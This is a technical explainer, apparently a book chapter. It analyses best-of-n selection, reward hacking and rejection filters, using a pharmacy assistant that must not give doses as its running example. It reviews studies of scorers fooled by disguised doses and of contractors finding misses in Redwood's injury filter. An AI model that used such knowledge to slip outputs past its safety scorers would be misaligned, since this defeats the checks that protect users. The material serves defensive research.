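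Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that n/(n + 1) is an upper limit on the win rate when ties are possible and count as half a win. The pharmacy's perfect appropriateness scorer only rates replies as acceptable or not, so most comparisons are ties between two acceptable replies. With four candidates its win rate is about 63%, and more candidates would hardly raise it. The relevance scorer would reach 80% if it gave every reply a different score, but 70% of the replies it selected would give a dose, so a high win rate is not evidence that an assistant follows a rule.

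The KL divergence measures how far best-of-n moves the output distribution from the reference model's. It is the average, over the responses that best-of-n returns, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each has become. Beirami and colleagues prove that it is at most

log n − (n − 1)/n

This is 0.64 nats for four candidates and 1.84 for 16. A small divergence suggests that the model keeps most of its other abilities, such as writing fluently. Beirami and colleagues show that the formula, which researchers had often treated as exact, can give a value far above the true divergence. If a model has only two equally likely responses, the true value never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n rises. Mroueh proves the same upper bound under weaker assumptions, and shows that it is exact if every response has its own score and the scores vary continuously.

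With four candidates and the perfect appropriateness scorer, the divergence for the parent's question is only about 0.28 nats. The scorer removes almost all the doses but leaves the referrals and product information in their original proportions, so the result is close to the pharmacy's ideal distribution.

Finally, best-of-n can make no response more than n times as likely as before. It can return a response only if at least one candidate is that response. Each candidate has probability p(y|x) of being y, and the chance that at least one of them is y cannot exceed the sum of these probabilities:

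probability of returning y ≤ n × p(y|x)

The same argument works for any group of responses, and it holds however bad the score is, because it doesn't depend on the score. The model gives a wrong dose 1% of the time, so with four candidates the assistant will give one at most 4% of the time, however the software chooses among them.

The limit is useless for common outputs, since four times 26% is more than 100%. The exact chance that at least one of four candidates contains a dose is 70%, so the relevance scorer does as badly as any way of choosing among four candidates could. The limit also applies to good responses. If the model produces the ideal answer once in 1,000 attempts, choosing among 16 candidates will return it at most 1.6% of the time.

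### Why the average rate misleads

With eight candidates and a perfect score, the chance of a dose falls to about 2 in 100,000. Raising the average rate of bad outputs, p, to the power n gives the corresponding figure for the whole service only if every prompt has the same rate.

Suppose 99% of the pharmacy's prompts produce a bad output 0.1% of the time, and the other 1% do so 90% of the time. The average is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.9, or almost exactly 1%. With four candidates and a perfect scorer, the correct calculation raises each prompt's own rate to the fourth power before averaging:

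0.99 × 0.001⁴ + 0.01 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.0066

About 0.66% of replies are still bad. Raising the average failure rate of 0.01 to the fourth power gives one in 100 million, which is too low by a factor of more than 600,000. Sampling four candidates nearly eliminates failures on the easy prompts, which were already rare, but removes only about a quarter of those on the hard prompts.

| Candidates | Forecast from the average rate | Actual rate |
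|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 4 | 0.000001% | 0.66% |
| 16 | practically zero | 0.19% |

The pharmacy would need 88 candidates to bring the rate down to one in a million. If the model stated a dose every time on some prompts, no number of candidates would help with those. Uneven rates never make the forecast too pessimistic, because the average of the nth powers is at least as large as the nth power of the average. The error occurs even though the candidates are drawn independently for a given prompt, because they all share that prompt, and a prompt that leads the model to state a dose in one candidate will probably lead it to state one in another.

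One such hard prompt might be the earlier request to complete a sentence from the leaflet, to which the model, without an instruction, states a dose 95% of the time. All four candidates would then contain a dose in 81% of cases. A customer who finds such a wording can reuse it, so hard prompts may rise above 1% of traffic.

A low temperature makes the problem worse by making the candidates more alike. Suppose a customer words a question so that, at a temperature of 1, the model has a 60% chance of stating a dose, a 25% chance of referring the customer to the pharmacist and a 15% chance of giving product information. All four candidates will then contain a dose 13% of the time. If the first word determines the kind of reply, as in the earlier example, lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the chance of a dose to 81% for each candidate and 43% for all four. With greedy decoding, the candidates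 are identical, so ranking them has no effect.

The pharmacy can avoid the faulty forecast by testing the complete system, with all its candidates and the real scorer, on a realistic mix of prompts. It should also sample many replies to any prompt that has produced a dose even once. A single failure can't show whether a prompt produces a dose in 5% of sampled replies or in 90%. With four candidates and a perfect scorer, the system would almost never return a dose at the 5% rate, but at the 90% rate it would still return one about two thirds of the time.

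### When every candidate is bad

Like guidance and Safe Beam Search, best-of-n only compares its options with one another, so it always returns one, even if none is acceptable. In about one in 219 conversations, all four replies to the parent's question contain a dose, and the assistant sends the highest-scoring one.

Cho and colleagues had the same problem with Viola, where some messages had no good candidate reply. In that system, templates competed with the generated replies. The pharmacy could likewise add a fixed referral to every list of candidates, or it could let the software reject them all when none scores above a threshold. Without either safeguard, if the model states a dose in 90% of its replies to a prompt, even a perfect scorer would return a dose on 66% of attempts.

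## What happens when the score is wrong

The pharmacy will score replies with a classifier or reward model that is usually right, but picking the highest-scoring of many candidates tends to select replies it has scored too high. Extra candidates can therefore make the assistant worse, which would never happen with a perfect scorer.

The true score, r\*(x, y), measures what the deployer cares about. For the pharmacy, it is 1 if a reply contains no dose and 0 if it does. A pharmacist can score a few hundred replies this way, but nobody can do so for every reply. The proxy score, r̂(x, y), is the number the software computes and uses to rank replies. Reward hacking means the proxy score rises while the true score falls.

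### How a rare mistake becomes common

Suppose the pharmacy's scorer makes only one error. It misses doses worded as referrals, such as "Our pharmacist would tell you half a tablet," and ranks these replies above all others. If the model writes such a reply once in 1,000 attempts, best-of-n returns one with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ, the chance that at least one of the n candidates is such a reply.

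The scorer gets everything else right. It ranks the other replies that state a dose, which make up 25.9% of all replies, below every acceptable reply. Best-of-n therefore returns one of them only when all n samples are of this kind, which happens with probability 0.259ⁿ.

| Candidates | Disguised dose returned | Recognised dose returned | Any dose returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 25.9% | 26% |
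| 4 | 0.4% | 0.45% | 0.85% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.12% | 0.62% |
| 16 | 1.6% | practically zero | 1.6% |
| 100 | 9.5% | practically zero | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% | practically zero | 63% |

The assistant states a dose least often with five candidates. With more than five, there are hardly any recognised doses left to remove, and each extra candidate is another chance to draw a disguised one. With 1,000 candidates, the assistant states a dose more than twice as often as with no control.

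This scorer would get excellent results on standard tests. It ranks two random replies correctly at least 99.8% of the time, because it can make a mistake only when exactly one of them contains a disguised dose.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare choosing the highest-scoring response to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. If 16 candidates are equally good and their scores differ only by independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 point, the winner's score is too high by 1.8 points on average. With 1,000 candidates, the average rises to 3.2 points. This is harmless if the candidates are equally good, but not if the most overrated responses are also bad. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*,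 give a reason to expect the harmful case, which is that large samples include unusual responses, on which a reward model is more likely to be wrong.

### Measuring the rise and fall

The classic experiment is by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge responses at every value of n would have cost too much, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for them. The gold model labelled pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models on those labels. They then ran best-of-n with a proxy and scored the returned responses with the gold model. This formula fitted the average gain in gold score:

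gain = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model, α is how fast the score improves at first, and β is how fast the proxy's errors offset that improvement. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β.

With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, and the standard formula for the divergence of best-of-n, the gain is 0.64 with four candidates and 0.90 with 16. It peaks at 1.00 with about 147 and falls to 0.95 with 1,000. The curve is flat because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. A deployer with such a scorer would get most of the benefit from 16 candidates and would lose little on average by going past the peak. However, the gold model is itself a reward model, so the experiment cannot detect errors that the gold model shares with the proxies.

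Khalaf and colleagues repeated the design with small open models. In some runs, they corrupted a quarter of the proxy's training labels. Some proxies produced the same rise and fall. When a proxy's scores conflicted with the gold model's throughout, it was best to ignore the proxy and return an ordinary sample.

They also state a theorem that, as the number of candidates grows, the average true score either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once. As stated, this is too general, because the average can reverse more than once. Suppose replies are ranked by proxy score, and the bottom half are bad, the next 49% are good, and the top 1% are bad except for the highest-scoring one in 100,000 of all replies, which are good. The chance of returning a good reply is then about 49% with one candidate, 90% with ten, 1% with 1,000 and almost 100% with a million. A deployer who finds one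 turning point shouldn't assume that it is the only one.

Tests of reward models have become harder. In most of *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a reward model has to pick the one good response out of four, so guessing would score 25%. Existing reward models scored about 20 points lower on it, on average, than on the original RewardBench. Picking from four responses is closer to best-of-n selection than comparing two, but a test with four hand-picked responses can't show whether a reward model would give the top score to a bad response that appears only once in 1,000 samples.

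### Is best-of-n the best use of an imperfect score?

Two theoretical papers seem to give opposite answers. Huang and colleagues measure a scorer by its mean squared error, ε², which is the average of (r̂ − r\*)² over responses from the reference model. They judge a selection method by the average true score of the responses it returns, compared with those from some better distribution that it is trying to match. Once n is large enough, the shortfall of best-of-n is at most, up to a constant factor:

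R × C × log(R/ε)/n + √n × ε

R is the highest possible score. C, the coverage, reflects how much more likely good responses are under the better distribution than under the reference model. The pharmacy's ideal distribution makes every acceptable reply 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as likely as the reference model does, so C is about 1.35.

The left-hand term shrinks as n grows, because a larger sample is more likely to include a good response. The right-hand term grows because best-of-n can increase a response's probability by up to a factor of n. The mean squared error on the responses it returns is therefore at most n × ε², and the root mean squared error is at most √n × ε.

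Huang and colleagues prove that losses of about this size can occur. Suppose a response has probability 0.01 and its proxy score is 0.3 too high, while all other scores are exact. Then ε² is 0.01 × 0.3², or 0.0009, and ε is 0.03. If the overrated response has the highest proxy score, best-of-100 returns it 63% of the time. If the other candidates include one whose true score is almost as high as that proxy score, the average loss is about 0.19, or six times ε.

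Even with the best choice of n, the shortfall of best-of-n can be about ε^(2/3), while the best possible method reduces it to about ε. For ε = 0.01, leaving out the other factors, the shortfalls are about 0.046 and 0.01.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, object to both of those measures. Developers usually train reward models on comparisons, so the size of a score has no clear meaning. Multiplying every score by ten changes the squared error but not the response that best-of-n returns. Sriraman and Block instead measure how often r̂ and r\* disagree about which of two random responses is better, counting a tie under only one of them as half a disagreement. They measure success by win rate, using the true score to decide each comparison.

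On these terms, the shortfall from reward hacking is at most about n × δ × log(1/δ), where δ is the pairwise error. A separate term covers good responses that are too rare to appear among n candidates. Sriraman and Block prove that, in the worst case, no method with the same samples and scores can beat well-tuned best-of-n by more than a logarithmic factor. But the hacking term grows with n, so best-of-n is optimal only if the deployer keeps n small enough.

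Both results can be true because a win rate measures how often a response loses, not by how much. In the earlier analysis, best-of-n did poorly when mistakes on rare responses caused large losses in true score. Such mistakes change few comparisons, so they barely affect the win rate. Sriraman and Block show that if true scores have no upper limit, the pairwise error can be arbitrarily close to zero while the loss in average true score is arbitrarily large.

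The papers agree about yes-or-no rules, for which win rate and average true score are equivalent. Huang and colleagues also find that well-tuned best-of-n is close to optimal for these rules, so the dispute hardly affects a pharmacy whose only requirement is that responses contain no doses. It would matter to a pharmacy that considers a wrong dose a thousand times worse than a correct one. In either case, "optimal" means only that no other selection method would do much better with the same scorer, so even an optimal method gives poor results if the scorer is poor.

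### What a win rate hides

The scorer with the blind spot shows how misleading a win rate can be. Suppose the pharmacy also cares which acceptable reply is most helpful, and the scorer ranks the acceptable replies correctly. It still puts replies with disguised doses at the top, when they belong at the bottom.

| Candidates | Win rate | Any dose returned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 26% |
| 5 | 82.9% | 0.62% |
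| 16 | 92.6% | 1.6% |
| 31 | 93.9% | 3.1% |
| 100 | 89.6% | 9.5% |

A pharmacy that tuned n, the number of candidates, by win rate would set it to 31. Its win rate would be 11 points higher than with five candidates, but its replies would contain doses five times as often. Almost all of those doses would be disguised, though the uncontrolled model produces disguised doses in only 0.1% of replies.

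This happens because a reply that gives a dose counts as one lost comparison, the same as a slightly clumsy sentence. When bad outputs are rare, small improvements to the many ordinary replies easily outweigh them. Any average over ordinary replies, including the gold score in the earlier experiments, has this weakness, so a deployer has to count bad outputs separately.

### Tuning the number of candidates

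The simplest remedy is to stop at the right n. HedgeTune, a procedure by Khalaf and colleagues, finds it from one set of labelled responses:

1. Sample responses from the reference model and record a proxy score and a true score for each.
2. Replace each proxy score with its percentile, u, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest.
3. Work out the average true score that best-of-n would achieve. The highest of n random percentiles has density n × uⁿ⁻¹, so this is the integral of r\*(u) × n × uⁿ⁻¹ from 0 to 1.
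4. Find the n at which the average stops rising, and round it to a whole number.

For the pharmacy's scorer, the integral is 0.999ⁿ − 0.259ⁿ. It peaks at n = 5.3, which rounds to the five candidates in the table. Tuning avoids the decline after this peak but can't make the peak higher.

The procedure needs true scores. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them from a stronger language model or a reward model too expensive for everyday use, but the pharmacy would then be tuning to that model's errors. The pharmacy would also need a different n for each kind of message. When asked to complete a sentence from the leaflet, the model states a dose 95% of the time, so choosing among five candidates would still produce a dose in 77% of cases. The best n for that request is 77, which reduces the rate to 9%, assuming that disguised doses are still one reply in 1,000. Huang and colleagues warn that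 it may be impossible to know where hacking begins on a particular prompt.

### Following the score less closely

Other remedies keep a large sample but don't always take the top-scoring candidate. Soft best-of-n samples n candidates, gives each a score r̂, and draws one at random with probability proportional to e^(λr̂). At λ = 0 every candidate is equally likely, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n.

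Huang and colleagues propose a different rule, which they call inference-time pessimism. It maximises the average proxy score minus a penalty, β times the χ² divergence from the reference model. This grows much faster than the KL divergence when a response becomes many times more likely. The software does the following:

1. Sample N responses and score them.
2. Find the cutoff t at which the average of (r̂ − t)/β over those responses is 1, counting negative values as 0.
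3. Go through N further samples, accepting each with probability (r̂ − t)/(R − t), or never if its score is below t. Return the first one accepted.
4. If none is accepted, return one more sample, whatever its score.

The table compares the rules on four kinds of reply with invented scores between 0 and 1. For simplicity, the model produces each kind equally often, soft best-of-n has one of each to choose from, and the last column leaves out step 4. The resulting cutoff is 0.3.

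| Reply | Proxy score | Best-of-n | Soft best-of-n, λ = 2 | Pessimism, β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised dose | 1.0 | 100% | 50% | 58% |
| Referral | 0.6 | 0% | 22% | 25% |
| Product information | 0.5 | 0% | 18% | 17% |
| Plain dose | 0.2 | 0% | 10% | 0% |

Both alternatives return the disguised dose less often, but soft best-of-n sometimes returns the plain dose, which the scorer had correctly ranked last. That tradeoff may be acceptable when candidates differ only in quality, but it is a poor choice when a rule allows no exceptions.

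In a synthetic test, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 responses to one prompt and made the proxy score equal to the true score, except among the top 5%, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true score. From about 50 candidates on, soft best-of-n with the best λ had an average true score about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n. With trained proxies, its true score reached the peak and stayed there instead of declining. In both tests, the researchers needed true scores to choose λ.

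They also propose Best-of-Poisson, which draws the number of candidates at random for each message. If proxy scores are evenly spread, as they assume, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the smallest that can achieve the same average proxy score. This makes it very efficient at raising the proxy score, even where the proxy is wrong, so it needs the same tuning.

Pessimism has a firmer guarantee than best-of-n. However many samples the software draws, the rule it approximates makes no response more than (R − t)/β times as likely, which is 2.3 times in the example. Best-of-n can make a response up to n times as likely, so its limit rises with the number of samples. The best β depends on the coverage and on the scorer's error, which a deployer rarely knows, so β also has to be tuned on examples with true scores. Step 4 would be risky for the pharmacy because it returns an unchecked reply,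 so a fixed referral would be safer.

Huang and colleagues had Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, answer school mathematics questions, and scored the answers with four reward models. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy compared with a single sampled answer, with margins of about 1 point.

| Reward model | Best of 8,192 | Pessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6% | +0.9% |
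| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| Armo-RM (7 billion) | +13.1% | +12.4% |

With the weakest scorer, choosing from 8,192 answers was worse than not choosing, and pessimism prevented that loss. Pessimism made no clear difference with the two largest scorers. The comparison also favours pessimism, because the researchers tuned β but fixed n at a very high value. Sriraman and Block conclude from the same experiments that tuned best-of-n was mostly either more accurate or needed fewer samples.

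In Sriraman and Block's own, simpler variant, the software samples N responses, keeps the top N/M by proxy score and returns one of those at random. With N = 1,000 and M = 5, it picks from the top 200. On average, one of the 1,000 replies is a disguised dose, so the pharmacy's assistant returns it about 0.5% of the time, compared with 63% for best-of-1,000. Sriraman and Block prove that this method is close to optimal for win rate and that its guarantee does not weaken as N grows. They report no experiments.

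That 0.5% is hardly better than the rate best-of-5 achieves with far fewer samples. The right M, like the right n, depends on the prompt. A smaller M would help on the parent's question. With M = 1.4, the software would keep the top 715 replies, which would include almost no recognised doses, and the rate would fall to about 0.14%. But if another prompt led the model to state a dose 90% of the time, most of the top 715 replies would contain one.

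### Pooling several scorers

If one scorer has a blind spot, another may not share it. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, combine several models in what they call a sharpened logarithmic opinion pool, or SLOP:

1. Sample n candidates from one of the models, the reference model.
2. Score every candidate with every model in the pool. A language model's score is the logarithm of the probability it gives the candidate, and a reward model can supply its usual score.
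3. Multiply each model's score by a weight and add the results. Then subtract the reference model's unweighted score, because the sampling has already favoured candidates that it finds likely.
4. Draw a candidate as in soft best-of-n, or simply return the one with the highest total.

The software learns the weights from questions with known answers. It starts with every weight at 1 and repeatedly adjusts them in the direction that most increases the average true score. A weight can become negative, which is useful when a scorer is wrong more often than chance, because that scorer tends to rate wrong answers above right ones.

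Wang and colleagues pooled four small language models on school mathematics, using 200 questions to set the weights and 1,119 to test them. The table shows average accuracy for samples of 20 to 200 candidates. The last column shows the results of selecting the highest total.

| Reference model | Single answer | Strongest version of best-of-n | SLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 59.4% | 62.8% |
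| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 63.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 75.5% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.5% | 84.3% |

SLOP beat best-of-n by one to three points for the three weaker models and made no difference for the strongest. With Gemma-3 and Qwen2 as reference models, the calibration gave Phi-3.5-mini by far the largest weight, so much of the improvement over a single answer probably came from a better model scoring a weaker model's answers.

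Pooling scorers helps less when they make the same mistakes. In an idealised case with yes-or-no answers and normally distributed scores, Wang and colleagues show that m equally good scorers are equivalent to m/(1 + η(m − 1)) independent ones, where η is the correlation between them. At η = 0.5, ten scorers are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and adding more never takes the equivalent above two. Three dose detectors trained on the same labelled replies would probably all miss "Our pharmacist would tell you half a tablet". Adding one trained by another team on different data would be more useful. Wang and colleagues did not test safety, but list it as a direction for further work.

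### Finding the replies that fool the scorer

HedgeTune, the choice of λ or β, and the SLOP weights depend on labelled examples, and a random sample of ordinary size may not include the failure that matters. A set of 200 random replies to the parent's question has an 18% chance of containing a disguised dose. Even a set of 1,000 would miss it 37% of the time, and more candidates would then always appear better in calibration.

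The pharmacy can use the scorer to find these replies. If it samples 10,000 replies to the question, about ten will be disguised doses, and the scorer will rank them all at the top. A pharmacist who reads only the 50 highest-scoring replies will almost certainly see them. The pharmacy can add those replies to the scorer's training data as bad examples, retrain it and repeat the search, since the new scorer may make different mistakes. The search has to cover many kinds of question, because a reply about ibuprofen that the scorer wrongly ranks highly may never come up in a conversation about cough syrup.

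## Rejecting responses below a threshold and sampling again

Best-of-n returns its highest-scoring candidate even when every candidate states a dose. A filter can reject them all, and the software then samples again until a response reaches the threshold.

### What share of the returned responses is bad

For any one prompt, three numbers determine the result. The bad-output rate, p, is the probability that a sampled response breaks the rule. The miss rate, m, is the share of bad responses that the filter passes. The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of acceptable responses that it rejects. Each draw then has four possible outcomes:

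| | Filter passes it | Filter rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Bad response | pm | p(1 − m) |
| Acceptable response | (1 − p)(1 − f) | (1 − p)f |

The software returns only responses from the middle column, so the bad share of what it returns is:

pm / (pm + (1 − p)(1 − f))

Suppose the pharmacy's filter misses 0.1% of doses and rejects 25% of acceptable replies. For the parent's question, where p is 0.26, the share of replies passing the filter that contain a dose is 0.00026/(0.00026 + 0.555), or about 0.05%. For the request to complete a sentence from the leaflet, where p is 0.95, it is 0.00095/(0.00095 + 0.0375), or about 2.5%, which is roughly fifty times as high.

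The odds form shows why:

odds of a bad response after filtering = p/(1 − p) × m/(1 − f)

This filter divides the odds by 750 on every prompt, so the final odds still depend on the starting odds, which an instruction in the system prompt can lower. If the instruction divides the odds by 11, as in the earlier example, the rate on the leaflet request falls from 2.5% to about 0.2%. This assumes that the doses that still appear despite the instruction are no harder to detect than the others, which the pharmacy would have to check.

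False alarms slightly increase the bad share, because they remove acceptable replies from what the software returns. With no false alarms, the bad share for the parent's question would be 0.035% instead of 0.047%. A stricter threshold usually lowers m and raises f, and it reduces the bad share only if m shrinks by a larger factor than 1 − f does. If the filter made no errors of either kind, it would produce the pharmacy's ideal distribution.

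### What more draws change

Each new response faces the same filter, so a filter that misses one dose in 1,000 on the first draw also misses one in 1,000 on the tenth. More draws only make it likelier that something passes. On the parent's question, a response passes after 1.8 draws on average. On the leaflet request it takes 26, and a deployer would normally set a limit and send a fixed message when the software reaches it. The limit has a large effect on the leaflet request:

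| Most draws allowed | Dose returned | Acceptable reply returned | Fixed message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 3.8% | 96.2% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 14.2% | 85.5% |
| 20 | 1.3% | 53.0% | 45.7% |
| 100 | 2.4% | 95.6% | 2.0% |

With a single draw, the chance of returning a dose is pm, which never exceeds the miss rate, even on a prompt where the model always states a dose. Sampling again reduces the number of fixed messages but removes that limit. If the model always states a dose and the software keeps drawing until a response passes, the customer is certain to get a dose.

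### An injury filter for stories

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), from the AI safety group Redwood Research, tested how reliable a very strict filter could be. Its models were small and are now out of date, but the experiment measured every quantity in the formula. A language model read three sentences of a story and had to write a fourth without describing anyone being injured.

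A sentence broke the rule if, on its most natural reading, it introduced an injury at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, or revealed that an earlier injury was worse than it had seemed. Illness and death also counted. The model that wrote the sentences had 2.7 billion parameters and had been further trained on fan fiction. The filter was a separate classifier with 304 million parameters.

Contractors labelled 166,210 examples for the filter's training by answering "yes", "no" or "unsure" to whether the last sentence contained an injury. The researchers counted "unsure" as "yes" to make the filter cautious. About 10% of the examples had an injury in the last sentence, because the researchers had favoured violent stories.

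The filter estimated the probability that a sentence contained an injury. To choose a threshold, the researchers asked contractors which of two unfiltered sentences continued a story better. From these answers they calculated, for each possible threshold, how often people would prefer filtered text to unfiltered text. This rate would be 50% if the two were equally good. They chose the strictest threshold for which the lower end of the rate's 95% confidence interval was still above 48%. For the baseline filter, this threshold was 0.174%, so it rejected any sentence it estimated had more than about a 1 in 575 chance of containing an injury.

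They then tested the filter on 100,033 new examples, this time without favouring violent stories. Two contractors labelled each one, and a third settled disagreements. They found 2,447 injurious sentences, so p was about 2.4%.

| | Baseline filter | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Injurious sentences missed | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| False-alarm rate | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Preference over unfiltered text | 49.3% | 49.4% |
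| Estimated failures per 100,000 outputs | 3.0 | 2.2 |

The baseline filter reduced failures about 800-fold. Two misses are too few to estimate the baseline's failure rate precisely, and the 95% interval runs from 0 to 7 in 100,000. Neither preference rate differs significantly from 50%, so readers hardly noticed the filter, although it rejected a quarter of the harmless sentences.

Calculating the failure rate as the bad share of all the test sentences that passed gives too little weight to hard prompts, those for which the filter rejects most sentences. In use, the software keeps drawing until a sentence passes, so a hard prompt leads to about as many final outputs as an easy one. In the earlier example, 99% of the pharmacy's prompts produce a bad output 0.1% of the time and 1% do so 90% of the time. With the pharmacy's filter, the pooled calculation gives 1.3 bad outputs per 100,000, but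 the true figure is 12. Ziegler and colleagues corrected for this by sampling 100 more sentences for each prompt and giving more weight to prompts whose sentences rarely passed.

The baseline's two misses contained no explicit injury. In one, a character says that she won't die forgotten, and the new text implies that Alex is dead: "She sighed. 'Not like Alex.'" The other only hinted that somebody had died in the past.

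False alarms matter little here because a story can continue in many harmless ways. One version of the filter rejected a sentence about a large red button on the back of a truck, but another sentence would do. For some prompts, none of the 100 sampled sentences passed, and the software returned nothing. Ziegler and colleagues say that other open-ended tasks may not tolerate such a strict threshold. The pharmacy's task might not, because if all the filter's false alarms fell on replies that mention a tablet's strength, a customer who asked which strengths the pharmacy sells would never get an answer, however many draws the software made.

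### People looking for misses

Adversarial training means collecting examples that a classifier gets wrong and training it on them. Ziegler and colleagues paid contractors to write injurious text that the classifier would pass, used another language model to paraphrase it, and then gave the contractors an editing tool that made the work faster. These methods added nearly 19,000 training examples. After the training, the average time contractors needed to find a new failure rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it.

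The training therefore doubled the effort needed to fool the filter but did not noticeably change the failure rate on ordinary stories. Even 44 minutes is much less time than random search would take. At 3 failures in 100,000, someone would have to read about 33,000 of the baseline system's outputs to find one, which would take more than 90 hours at ten seconds each. The comparison makes the system look somewhat weaker than it was, because the contractors could edit both the story and its last sentence, while a user could change only the prompt. The language model might never produce some of the sentences the contractors found.

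Many of the contractors' examples were also borderline. Labellers disagreed on 0.4% of the ordinary test examples but on 10% of the examples written to fool the filter. Still, one of the researchers found a sentence after about an hour that the filter passed even though a character unmistakably dies in it. Ziegler and colleagues expected larger classifiers to do much better, but thought they would still fail in the same general way.

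### Unit tests and the cost of errors

Programmers often filter generated code with unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with known answers. A wrong program passes if its faults affect only inputs the tests leave out. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how often this happens on two collections of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used each collection's original tests as the filter and a much larger set of tests to check whether the accepted programs were correct.

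Sampling more programs for a task doesn't change the share of passing programs that are correct, so this share is a ceiling on accuracy. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model fitted to the results of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, on HumanEval. In the fitted model, all correct programs pass, and so do 25% of wrong ones. Llama writes a correct program 87% of the time on the easier 58% of tasks and 13% of the time on the harder 42%. As a result, 3.6% of the passing programs are wrong on easy tasks and 63% are wrong on hard ones.

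The table shows what these figures imply. In the last column, a correct program counts as 1, a wrong one as −2 and no program as 0.

| Most attempts allowed | Correct | Wrong | No program | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 33.1% | 0.34 |
| 2 | 64.4% | 17.2% | 18.4% | 0.30 |
| 5 | 69.8% | 25.3% | 5.0% | 0.19 |
| No limit | 71.6% | 28.4% | 0% | 0.15 |

Accuracy keeps rising towards its ceiling of 71.6%, but errors rise faster. Almost all the easy tasks are finished after one or two attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong than right. If an error is twice as bad as a correct program is good, the best policy is to try once and then give up. If it is ten times as bad, even one attempt does more harm than good.

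Stroebl and colleagues measured the same pattern. When the penalty for an error was four times the value of a correct program, five attempts or fewer were best for all four of the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. For some models the error rate rose only slowly, and these benefited from many more attempts when the penalty was low. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

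Weaker models also had a lower ceiling, because a larger share of their accepted programs were wrong. Some could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, a stronger model, even with unlimited sampling. The formula predicts part of this gap, since a weaker model has a higher p and would have a larger bad share even if the miss rate were the same. Stroebl and colleagues suspect that weaker models also write more fragile programs that happen to fit the tests, which would raise the miss rate. A pharmacy that switches to a cheaper language model therefore can't assume that its filter will work as well as before.

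These language models are old, and better ones would fail less often. But the ceiling remains as long as m is above zero and the model sometimes writes bad outputs.

The pharmacy can use the same reasoning to decide when to stop. Another draw is worthwhile only if the expected benefit of an acceptable reply, (1 − p)(1 − f) times its value, exceeds the expected harm of a dose, pm times the harm if one gets through. With the pharmacy's filter, drawing at all for the parent's question is worthwhile unless the harm of a dose is more than about 2,100 times the value of an acceptable reply. For the leaflet request, the figure is about 40.

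For a new message, p is unknown, but each rejection is evidence that it is high. Suppose 1% of dose questions are like the leaflet request and the rest are like the parent's. After five rejections in a row, the chance that the message is like the leaflet request rises from 1% to 32%. A low limit on draws, followed by a fixed referral to the pharmacist, avoids using most of the extra draws on the messages where they are most dangerous.

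Some tasks have an exact checker. A proof checker verifies every step of a formal mathematical proof and passes only valid ones, so m is zero and the bad share is zero for any p. If the checker runs out of time on a valid proof, the software can sample another. Extra attempts use only computing time, so even a language model that finds a proof once in 10,000 attempts is useful. No exact checker exists for recognising doses in ordinary language.

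### Filters in chatbots

Chatbot builders often combine a filter with a fixed reply instead of sampling again. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) tested this on BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters. A classifier checked the user's message and the chatbot's reply. If it flagged either, the chatbot proposed a new topic, picked at random from a list of harmless ones.

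To improve the classifier, the researchers paid people to talk with several chatbots and try to provoke offensive replies. They trained the classifier on about 5,000 of these conversations and set aside 180 others as a test. Three people judged each reply in the test.

| Filter | Acceptable replies when provoked | Changes of subject in ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | none |
| Safety classifier | 87.2% | 2.6% |
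| Safety classifier trained on provoked conversations | 94.4% | 0.3% |
| The same, plus a classifier for sensitive topics | 96.6% | 4.8% |

Training on provoked conversations reduced both kinds of error, so better data can do more than a stricter threshold, which reduces one kind but increases the other. It is less clear how much the topic classifier helped, because the last two rows differ by only four replies out of 180. The classifier also made the chatbot change the subject 16 times as often in ordinary chat, although people did not find the conversations significantly less engaging.

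The researchers also tried using the original safety classifier during training. Wherever it flagged a conversation, they replaced the chatbot's training reply with a change of subject. Without a filter, the resulting chatbot gave acceptable replies 75.6% of the time, compared with 87.2% when the same classifier was used as a filter.

### Classifiers on a deployed assistant

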